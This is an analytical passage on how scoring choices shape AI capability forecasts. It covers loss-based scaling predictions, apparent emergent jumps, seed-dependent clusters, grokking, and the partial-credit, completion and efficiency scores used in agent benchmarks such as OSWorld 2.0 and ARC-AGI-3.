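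*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that forecasts of this kind from loss on general text assume that the average loss is sufficient to predict every task and that accuracy is a logistic function of loss. Even if both assumptions hold, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted accuracy, especially where accuracy changes fastest. On a four-option test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75 and k = 10, underestimating the loss by 0.05 raises the forecast by about 9 percentage points in the middle of the rise, but by only 0.3 points where the loss is still 0.5 above L₀. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that the fitted sigmoid is sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure.

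A close fit to past models is weak evidence that a curve will predict future ones accurately. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' comparisons on ARC Challenge, the two-step curve fitted the smaller runs better than a direct curve from compute to accuracy did, but it predicted the larger runs inaccurately.

### How often the forecasts hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related benchmark scores to loss on general text. Only 18 (39%) followed the smooth curve that forecasts based on loss assume. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

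To get the 39% figure, the researchers counted a task as predictable if its score was roughly linear in a simple transform of the loss, and they classed sigmoid-like "breakthroughs" as irregular. A two-step forecast with a sigmoid could in principle handle some of those, so the figure is not a success rate for two-step forecasting in general. The figure also reflects a loss measured on general text, not on the right answers to the task.

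Lourie and colleagues' other finding, which is harder to discount, is that changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the order reversed. On Commonsense QA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The first study offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. This is consistent with the role of wrong options, though nobody isolated it as the cause.

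*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the later literature that well-chosen scores reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it. It also cites evidence that loss on general text tracks ability across model sizes, architectures and training settings if the training data stay the same. This would explain why forecasts within one developer's series of models often hold while comparisons between training datasets go wrong.

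A forecast in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) shows how well the method can do under favourable conditions. It used a separate loss curve and sigmoid for each of 17 tasks, averaged the results, and converted the average into a score on a wider suite called CORE. The predicted score was 0.3837 and the observed score was 0.3865. Keeping the tasks separate avoids assuming that one average loss fits them all. But the researchers had selected the 17 tasks beforehand, and errors on single tasks can cancel in the total, so the close match is weaker evidence that the method can forecast any particular ability.

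Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted sigmoids to the upper range of model scores directly from compute, without using loss. Curves fitted to older generations of models mostly held for newer ones, except in mathematical reasoning, where newer models did better for the same compute. Evaluators can't predict that kind of improvement from training compute alone, whatever scoring scale they use.

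The hardest test is to forecast a rise from models that all still score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried this with Delphi, an open series of language models trained by one recipe on increasing amounts of compute. Delphi's loss is extremely regular. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that model's training. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, rose much less regularly. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems, while most of the smaller ones solved hardly any.

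When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to the smaller models alone, using the loss on worked solutions, they got a nearly flat line at zero and errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. GSM8K has no listed options, so wrong choices cannot explain these errors. The sigmoid was fitted only to near-zero accuracies, which did not show where the rise would start. Adding eleven stronger models from outside the series corrected the sigmoid, but the forecast was still inaccurate because the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in accuracy.

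### What a smooth score gives a forecaster

Log-likelihood lets a forecaster see improvement among models that all get the answer wrong, and it can often be extrapolated much further than accuracy can. That may be enough for choosing between two versions of one training recipe. Forecasting accuracy also requires knowing the loss at which models start to answer correctly, which has to be learned from models that already succeed or from some other measurement. As van Adrichem and colleagues point out, a developer training the strongest model in the world has no stronger models to learn this from.

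Their alternative is to make the benchmark easier by varying amounts. In the most accurate version, a stronger "teacher" model that has the worked solution influences each token the tested model produces. With enough help, even small models solve some problems, so the researchers can fit a single surface relating accuracy to compute and amount of help, then use it to predict accuracy without help. Using only Delphi models with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the accuracy of the largest model, which had a thousand times as much compute, to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided accuracy gave a prediction 13 points too low. The method needed several training runs at most compute budgets. With only one run at each, its average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

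The help has to reveal differences in ability between models. If an evaluator gives models the right answers to a random half of the questions, every model that scored 0 without help scores 50%. Accuracy rises smoothly with the number of answers given, but the increase doesn't show which model is closer to solving the problems unaided.

Log-likelihood can fail in a similar way. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models by their loss on worked solutions and compared that ranking with the models' true order on two hard benchmarks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. τ was 0.33 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. This was a severe test because the models differed by less than 1.5 percentage points in accuracy on each benchmark. Even so, a loss that changes smoothly within one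 series of models may be useless for deciding which of two models from different series is closer to getting the answers right.

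## Jumps that remain when the score is continuous

A continuous score changes only slightly when an AI model's probabilities change slightly, so it has no pass mark that could create a jump. Some abilities still seem to appear suddenly on such scores, or on scores that give partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists four tasks from Wei and colleagues on which even partial credit rose sharply: an arithmetic task, questions about the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transcription into the phonetic alphabet.

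The dispute over such cases mixes three questions: whether the change was sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether a new mechanism formed inside the model. The answers can differ, as they do for the first two questions when water freezes suddenly but at a known temperature, or when share prices move, mostly in small steps that nobody can forecast.

### Loss as the horizontal axis

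Progress curves usually plot scores against model size or training compute, but neither fully determines how much a model has learned. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it learned from more and better-filtered text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots scores against pre-training loss, a model's average loss on the general text it learns from.

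"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Checkpoints were saved about every 43 billion tokens and tested on twelve benchmarks. When each benchmark's scores are plotted against loss, the points from all three models fall on roughly the same curve, so models of different sizes got about the same score when they had the same loss.

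Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, they stayed at guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to guessing on the same four benchmarks. The evidence that scores start to climb at that loss therefore comes from only three training runs.

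Du and colleagues describe the pattern with this formula:

score above guessing = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. The formula allows f to start at zero, and the measured scores did climb gradually after the threshold. The finding is therefore a bend in the curve, which is a weaker claim than a jump from one level to another. On a chart with few models, a bend can still look like a jump, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic scores.

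The formula also explains why an ability can seem to belong to large models. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss reaches η when

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Below this size, the model does no better than guessing. A smaller model can reach the same loss with more training text, so the same ability can appear at different model sizes. The 2.2 figure also doesn't apply to every model, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

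A stretch of identical scores stays flat under any monotone transform of either axis. So if the scores before the threshold really are constant, rescaling the axes can't remove the bend; only scoring the individual questions differently could.

### Three scores with the same threshold

To check whether accuracy was causing the bend, Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints by two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. They found that performance rose above guessing at about the same loss on all three scores. They scored the two mathematics benchmarks only by exact match, so the delay that exact match causes on long answers could still explain the late rise there.

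The Brier score, where lower is better, was already falling before the threshold. Du and colleagues don't count this as progress because the scores were still no better than a model can get without reading the question. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 gets a Brier score of 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not. If each of the four options is correct a quarter of the time, its average score is 1.5. The model could halve that to 0.75 just by becoming less confident and giving each option a probability of 0.25.

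Du and colleagues use the same reasoning against the mirage paper's rescoring of LaMDA. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, in which case guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those values. If they are right about the division, much of the smooth improvement in the rescored curves happened among models still no better than guessing.

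However, a Brier score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model is only guessing. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%, and its top option is correct 40% of the time. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the model is so overconfident that its Brier score is 1.15. Du and colleagues' early checkpoints also stayed around 25% accuracy on MMLU, which is stronger evidence that those checkpoints were guessing.

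Other continuous scores do improve earlier. On almost all BIG-Bench tasks, the likelihood of the right answer rises smoothly during training. Du and colleagues reject this measure because the likelihood of the wrong answers can rise too, as in the photosynthesis example. Their evidence therefore concerns the ability to tell right options from wrong ones, and does not rule out earlier improvement in other respects.

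### Learning the subject or the answer format

MMLU labels its options A to D, so a model might know the answer but not how to match it to the right letter. The bend at 2.2 could simply mark the point where models learn to do this. An accuracy of 25% before the bend doesn't rule this out, because a model with no grasp of the format will still get about a quarter of the questions right if the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four options.

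Two results from Du and colleagues count against this explanation. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but its scores rose from the start. GSM8K is not multiple choice, yet its scores started to rise at about the same loss as MMLU's. Du and colleagues think RACE is easier because it supplies an article to answer from, while MMLU requires outside knowledge. This would explain why MMLU improves later than RACE, but not why GSM8K's school mathematics and MMLU's 57 subjects start improving at about the same loss. Rescoring the same checkpoints by the full text of each option, without the letters, would test the format explanation more directly.

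An experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that the multiple-choice format can be the obstacle. A Harvard team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that could already handle the format, and randomised its last attention layer and output layer. They then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they couldn't handle the format. When the share was 10%, some copies still scored near 0% while others scored 25% or more. When it was above 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher.

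Most of this improvement came from relearning how to answer, and only some copies also recovered knowledge. The failing copies scored 0%, whereas Du and colleagues' models stayed at 25%, so the two experiments may have measured different obstacles.

### The same network from many random seeds

The 80 copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random starting values and the order of the training examples. Developers usually train one large model of each size, so their charts can't show how much the result depends on the seed. The Harvard team studied this by training small networks from scratch on addition, with 200 seeds for each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that failed.

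The table shows how two clusters can produce a jump. It assumes that a failed run scores 0%, a successful run scores 90%, and larger networks succeed more often.

| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 65% | 58.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 76.5% | 90% |

The average rises in a straight line, but the most common score jumps between sizes 3 and 4. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, and a 41% chance of seeing the score drop at least once from one size to the next, which would make the ability look erratic. The average of 40.5% at size 3 is also misleading, because no network of that size scores anywhere near it.

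The real addition results were similar. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of networks scoring above 20% and the average score of those networks also rose gradually. But highly successful runs appeared suddenly at the step from two layers to three, which the researchers interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a chart with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

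On a counting task, widening the network lowered the average score over part of the range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

### Clusters on a continuous score

Exact match could have created the two clusters by turning small differences between networks into success or failure. To check, the Harvard team used a continuous score. They computed the loss on each token of the correct answer, took the largest of these losses, and averaged the result over all the test sums:

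error = average over answers of max(loss₁, loss₂, …, lossₙ)

Taking the largest loss doesn't introduce a threshold. When the worst token changes from one position in the answer to another, the two tokens have the same loss, so the score doesn't jump. The team computed each token's loss with the correct earlier tokens already in place, so one wrong digit can't suddenly change the network's input for later tokens.

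The largest loss on any token also shows failures that the average doesn't. For example, on a 40-token answer, one network might give 39 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.999 each and the remaining one 0.01, while a second network gives all 40 a probability of 0.89. Both have an average loss of about 0.12, but their largest losses are 4.6 and 0.12. If each network outputs its most likely token at every step, the first almost certainly gets one token wrong, while the second gets the whole answer right.

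The networks still formed two clusters on this score. The 80 Qwen copies trained with 10% MMLU questions also formed more than one cluster when scored by negative log-likelihood (p < 0.001 in a test against the closest single-peaked distribution). Some groups of weak models formed clusters on the continuous score that were not visible in their accuracy.

This is good evidence that exact match didn't create the clusters, but the number of peaks in a distribution can itself depend on the scale. Suppose many runs have log-odds of success that form a single bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 3. On a percentage scale, 23% of the runs score below 10%, another 23% score above 90%, and only 5% score between 45% and 55%. The single peak has become two because percentages squeeze together the runs at both ends. Loss has no upper limit, so it doesn't squeeze the worst runs together,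 but it still squeezes the best runs together near zero.

The team's grammar experiment is more convincing because models in the two clusters gave different kinds of answers. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that each fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" When 10% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, some seeds scored 0% on unambiguous test sentences and others scored 80–100%. When 90% did, six-layer networks mostly scored 100%, but a few scored 0%.

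In this case the average also jumped, from near 0% to about 80%, when the share of helpful sentences reached 10%. Averaging over seeds smooths a curve only if the chance of success changes gradually.

The Harvard team also found that the distribution of losses on general text had a single peak across 80 seeds. Near a breakthrough, the loss may therefore predict how likely a model is to acquire an ability without showing whether it has. This would qualify Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform alike. Berti and colleagues also cite a case from Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their abilities after a change of training data.

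Nobody knows whether the largest models would form clusters, since training dozens of them from different seeds would be too expensive. The evidence so far comes from small networks and partly randomised models.

### Thousands of models on one curve

Sun and Wang (2025) looked for jumps in released models. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results, covering 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. The fitted curves were smooth but often wavy, and gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (2024) applies the same statistical methods to a large set of evaluation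 results and also challenges the usual assumptions about emergent abilities.

However, pooling many models can hide jumps. Suppose that five model families all jump from 25% to 65%, but at different sizes: 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters. Their average score rises by 8 points at each of these sizes, which gives a nearly straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Families differ in their training text, so they are unlikely to reach the same loss at the same size.

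The statistical method can also hide jumps, because Sun and Wang fitted generalised additive models, which build a trend from smooth curves and so tend to turn a step into a slope. They allowed for differences between architectures, but the usual adjustment only raises or lowers each architecture's whole curve, so it doesn't line up jumps that occur at different model sizes. Their analysis is therefore good evidence against an ability appearing at the same size in all models, but much weaker evidence against jumps within individual model families.

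Averaging can hide changes within a benchmark too. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose steadily. Suppose three successive models score 40%, 50% and 40% on the easy half of a benchmark and 30%, 20% and 30% on the hard half. The average stays at 35%. If the next model scores 60% and 40%, the average jumps to 50%.

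### Predicting when a jump will come

Wu and Lo used these opposing trends to develop a method for predicting the point at which the total starts to rise and the scores beyond it. If such forecasts work on new models, a sharp rise in the total can be predicted from its parts. In 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues used hint-based forecasts to predict a sharp rise in mathematics scores from models that solved almost nothing unaided, which also suggests that sharp rises can be predictable.

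A curve may be smooth on some scale without having been predictable. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. Du and colleagues' threshold has a similar limitation. Once a developer has seen MMLU scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2, that threshold can help predict when other models trained on the same text will improve. But the developer could not have predicted the threshold from the flat scores before it.

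Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above that share, the models began to learn the facts. The transition also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is continuous, so a pass mark can't explain it. A transition is easier to forecast when its cause is known, and Gu and colleagues explain this one by treating the model as a learner with limited capacity to divide among its training data.

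If the random seed decides whether a model succeeds, a forecast can give only a probability. The Harvard team suggests predicting both the chance of success at a given size and the score of a successful run. On the addition task, both changed gradually once successful runs had appeared, even where individual runs jumped.

### Progress inside the network

Grokking is the clearest known case of gradual change underlying a sudden improvement. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic-like puzzles could memorise the training examples, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then rapidly learn to solve them. The jump happens during training, while the network's size stays the same. The loss on new examples also falls rapidly, so the jump isn't just a result of scoring by accuracy.

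In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining angles. The researchers removed this circular component from the outputs of checkpoints saved earlier in training and measured how much worse the answers to the training examples became. The effect grew steadily while performance on new examples was still poor. The network was therefore already relying on the circular method, but memorised answers were interfering with it. Performance on new examples improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers.

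This internal measure would have shown progress before the test score did, but the researchers could design it only after working out how the trained network added numbers. It explains the jump afterwards but wouldn't have forecast it for a task nobody had yet analysed. Zhao discusses such cases as "hidden progress". Larger models may behave similarly. Berti and colleagues report that Abramov and colleagues produced grokking on questions that require combining several real-world facts.

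Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that no accuracy curve can settle whether an ability is emergent. They require evidence of a simpler internal mechanism that explains the model's behaviour without referring to every weight. Berti and colleagues adopt this argument in their survey and turn it into three tests: whether a compact circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without further detail about the weights.

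Unlike the standard that Wei and colleagues proposed, this one doesn't depend on whether an ability appears suddenly or unpredictably. It is more useful for understanding how a model works than for warning of new abilities. According to the survey, interpretability researchers have begun to find suitable evidence for a handful of abilities, including abstract reasoning with symbols, but most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

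## Partial credit, completion and efficiency in agent tests

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so it can take an action, see the result and decide what to do next. Developers now test agents on tasks that take hundreds of actions. Evaluators can count only the tasks an agent finishes, which is exact match applied to a whole piece of work, or give partial credit for steps along the way. Some also score how few actions the agent needed, and all must decide what to do when an agent cheats. Four results from 2026 show how much these decisions matter.

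### A network task with 32 steps

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. According to The Decoder, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview therefore completed 38% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, while the rate of full completion rose from zero to 30%.

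An average of 16 steps out of 32 sounds like a model that should occasionally finish. Suppose that every step has the same chance p of success, that the steps are independent, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

and the chance of finishing is p³², the same formula as for exact match on a long answer.

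| AI model | Average steps | Implied p | Implied chance of finishing | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 22% | None |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 0.976 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than the formula implies, but this is weak evidence against equal steps. A model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten attempts in a row 9% of the time, and five in a row 29% of the time. A model with a 46% chance would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

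Differences in difficulty between steps could explain the shortfall. If the first 16 steps were easy and the 17th impossible, every attempt would complete 16 steps and none would finish. If instead the first step stopped half the attempts and all later steps were easy, the average would still be 16, but half the attempts would finish. An average of 16 can therefore occur with any completion rate from 0 to 50%.

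Mythos Preview's results suggest that the harder steps come in the second half, although seven failed attempts are too few to be sure. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. If every step were equally hard, the failed attempts would have stopped after an average of 13 or 14. The failed attempts got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the six-step gain over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete attempts.

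The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* adds that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. If its four failed attempts on The Last Ones also stopped after about 18 steps, it averaged about 26 steps. Average steps across the three models would then rise from 16 to 22 to 26, which looks like a slowdown, even though completions rose steadily from 0 to 3 to 6 out of 10.

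Neither shape is well established. Even if the two checkpoints were equally good, their completion counts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Chance affects average steps less, because every attempt adds information about how far the model got.

### Two scores for office work

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld used pass/fail scoring, which gives an agent that misses one final check the same zero as an agent that does nothing. The new version compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, and reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test an agent that explores unfamiliar software, writes them out. If task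 i gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks,

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1)/N

The best model in the OSWorld 2.0 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, has a binary score of 20.6%. In its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed a new frontier in computer use. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra on the benchmark. Plotted together, the two numbers would show scores more than tripling in about ten weeks.

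But 72.6% is a partial score. Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8% in the same run, so the change of scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the published figures of 20.6% and 72.6%.

The remaining 18 points aren't a reliable measure of progress either, because the two scores cover different sets of tasks. The Opus 4.8 run covered all 108 tasks in the June release, while OpenAI used the offline subset, which has 82 tasks in the August release that *RSIAgent* describes. If Opus 4.8 averaged 30% on the 26 tasks outside the subset, its partial score on the other 82 would be about 63%, and the gap to Astra would shrink to 10 points. If those 26 tasks were easier than average, the gap would grow. Setup failures can also affect scores. One of the 82 tasks failed to set up properly in the *RSIAgent* tests and counted as zero, which can lower a score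 by up to 1.2 points.

Astra's partial score doesn't determine its completion rate either. Opus 4.8 averaged 43% on the tasks it didn't finish. If Astra did the same, a partial score of 72.6% would mean it finished about 52% of the tasks. But it could also have finished very few and come close on nearly all the others.

The two scores can rank models differently. The table shows the benchmark paper's results for models that could send several actions at once, plus one model from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which reports both scores for two agents built to operate computers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

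| AI model | Binary score | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finished far fewer tasks. Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks when it could send several actions at once and 13.9% when it had to send them one at a time, but its partial score hardly changed (48.9% and 49.1%).

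The choice of score also affects whether extra computation seems worthwhile. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5. It completed 58% more tasks, but its partial score was only 11% higher. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra inference increases partial credit rather than completion. Its results for these two models seem to show the opposite, though comparing different models can't isolate the effect of extra tokens.

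The gap between partial and binary scores widens as tasks get longer. No model in the paper's comparison finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores stayed high. Binary scores on long tasks can therefore hide improvement, as exact match does on long answers.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and then complete a series of levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced it, scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

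level score = min(1, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores 0. A finished level scores (h/a)², capped at 1, where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. At launch, h was the number of actions that the second-best of about ten human testers needed. The ratio makes the score a measure of efficiency, and the cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. ARC Prize squares the ratio because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human would otherwise get half credit. With the square, it gets a quarter, and an agent that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

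Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the first levels work as tutorials. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, and the benchmark score is the mean over all games. To save money, the evaluators stop an agent once it has used five times the human action count for a level.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a change to the rules on April 14. The baseline became the median of the players who completed the level, and the cap rose to 1.15. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual interface for the games, gives the formula in the current scorer:

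level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

game score = min(share of weight completed, weighted average of level scores)

The limit on the game score means that extra efficiency on early levels can't make up for missing later ones. An agent that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

A game called ar25 shows how the formula works on real results. It has eight levels, so the weights add up to 36 and level 1 is worth 1/36 of the game, or 2.8%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.7 completed only this level and got a game score of 0.15%. It had needed 136 actions, which implies a human baseline of about 32:

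(32/136)² × 1/36 = 0.055 × 0.028 = 0.15%

Opus 4.8 completed the same level in 24 actions, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its squared ratio is (32/24)² = 1.78, which the cap reduces to 1.15. If it completed no other level, the limit on the game score would reduce this further, to the full 2.8%. Opus 4.7 also solved the level, but it used 5.7 times as many actions and earned one-eighteenth of the credit.

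### What the April rescoring changed

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the new rules. First, on at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly that could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one of the best players rewarded luck. Second, players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the old cap kept their other levels from making up for the bad one.

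Suppose the second-best player needed 16 actions on a level and the median player needed 20. An agent that took 40 actions would score (16/40)² = 16% before the change and (20/40)² = 25% after it. ARC Prize calls the overall effect marginal, at about half a percentage point.

For AI models at the time, however, half a point was more than their whole score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the revised paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, so its score doubled without any new actions. A quarter of a point hardly matters on a chart that runs to 100%, but growth rates calculated from the launch score would be twice as high as those calculated from the revised score.

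### How much of the rise the formula could create

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, 125 times Opus 4.6's revised score, with the same type of minimal software that ARC Prize uses to compare all models. The five-times limit makes it possible to calculate how much of this increase could come from the formula.

An agent that completes a level just within the limit gets (1/5)² = 4% of the level's weight, and no game can score more than the weight of its completed levels. With a benchmark score of s, the completed levels must therefore carry between s and 25s of the total weight. That range is 0.5% to 12.5% for Opus 4.6 and 62.7% to 100% for Astra. So the weight of completed levels rose at least fivefold, and greater efficiency can explain at most a factor of 25 in the 125-fold rise in score.

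The weights also make the rise steeper. An agent that plays at human efficiency scores 8% if it completes the first two levels of every eight-level game, 28% if it completes four, 58% if it completes six, and 100% if it completes all eight. Each step adds two levels, but the gains are 8, 19, 31 and 42 points. This may explain part of the acceleration on the leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July, and the rise from there to Astra's 62.7% is about what an agent would gain by completing six levels instead of four.

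In an extreme case, the formula could turn a doubling of completed levels into a 125-fold increase in score. If Opus 4.6 had completed two or three levels of every eight-level game, all at the lowest efficiency allowed, it would have completed 31% of the levels and still scored 0.5%. Astra could have scored 62.7% by completing as few as 63% of them. Replays of comparable models make this case unlikely, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which scored 0.18% and 0.43%, got nothing on several of the games that ARC Prize describes. The number of completed levels probably rose by a factor much greater than two but less than 125.

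*momom2's Shortform* objects that the metric punishes any performance below the human baseline so heavily that it is close to pass/fail. The formula alone isn't that strict, since an agent that takes 40% more actions than the baseline still gets half credit. But models' results are somewhat pass/fail in practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that has understood a game generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If so, most of the recent rise in scores comes from completing more levels, and the squaring in the formula has had less effect than it could have.

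momom2's complaint that the scale can't measure superhuman play is harder to answer. In one set of runs, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. An agent that halves the baseline has a squared ratio of 4, and the scorer cuts it to 1.15. *VISTA* reports total actions as well, to separate runs that get the same score with different efficiency. Any further gain in efficiency at the top would look like a plateau on the official scale.

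An average person would score below 100%, because the baseline on each level includes only the people who completed it, and those who gave up get no credit for the levels they missed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The software around the model

The harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls which information, memory and tools the model can use. A jump on a chart can come from changing the harness, which changes the model's outputs, or from changing the scoring scale, which changes only the numbers assigned to those outputs.

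Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% under the same formula with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing memory. OpenAI had found a similar effect on the public games with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary.

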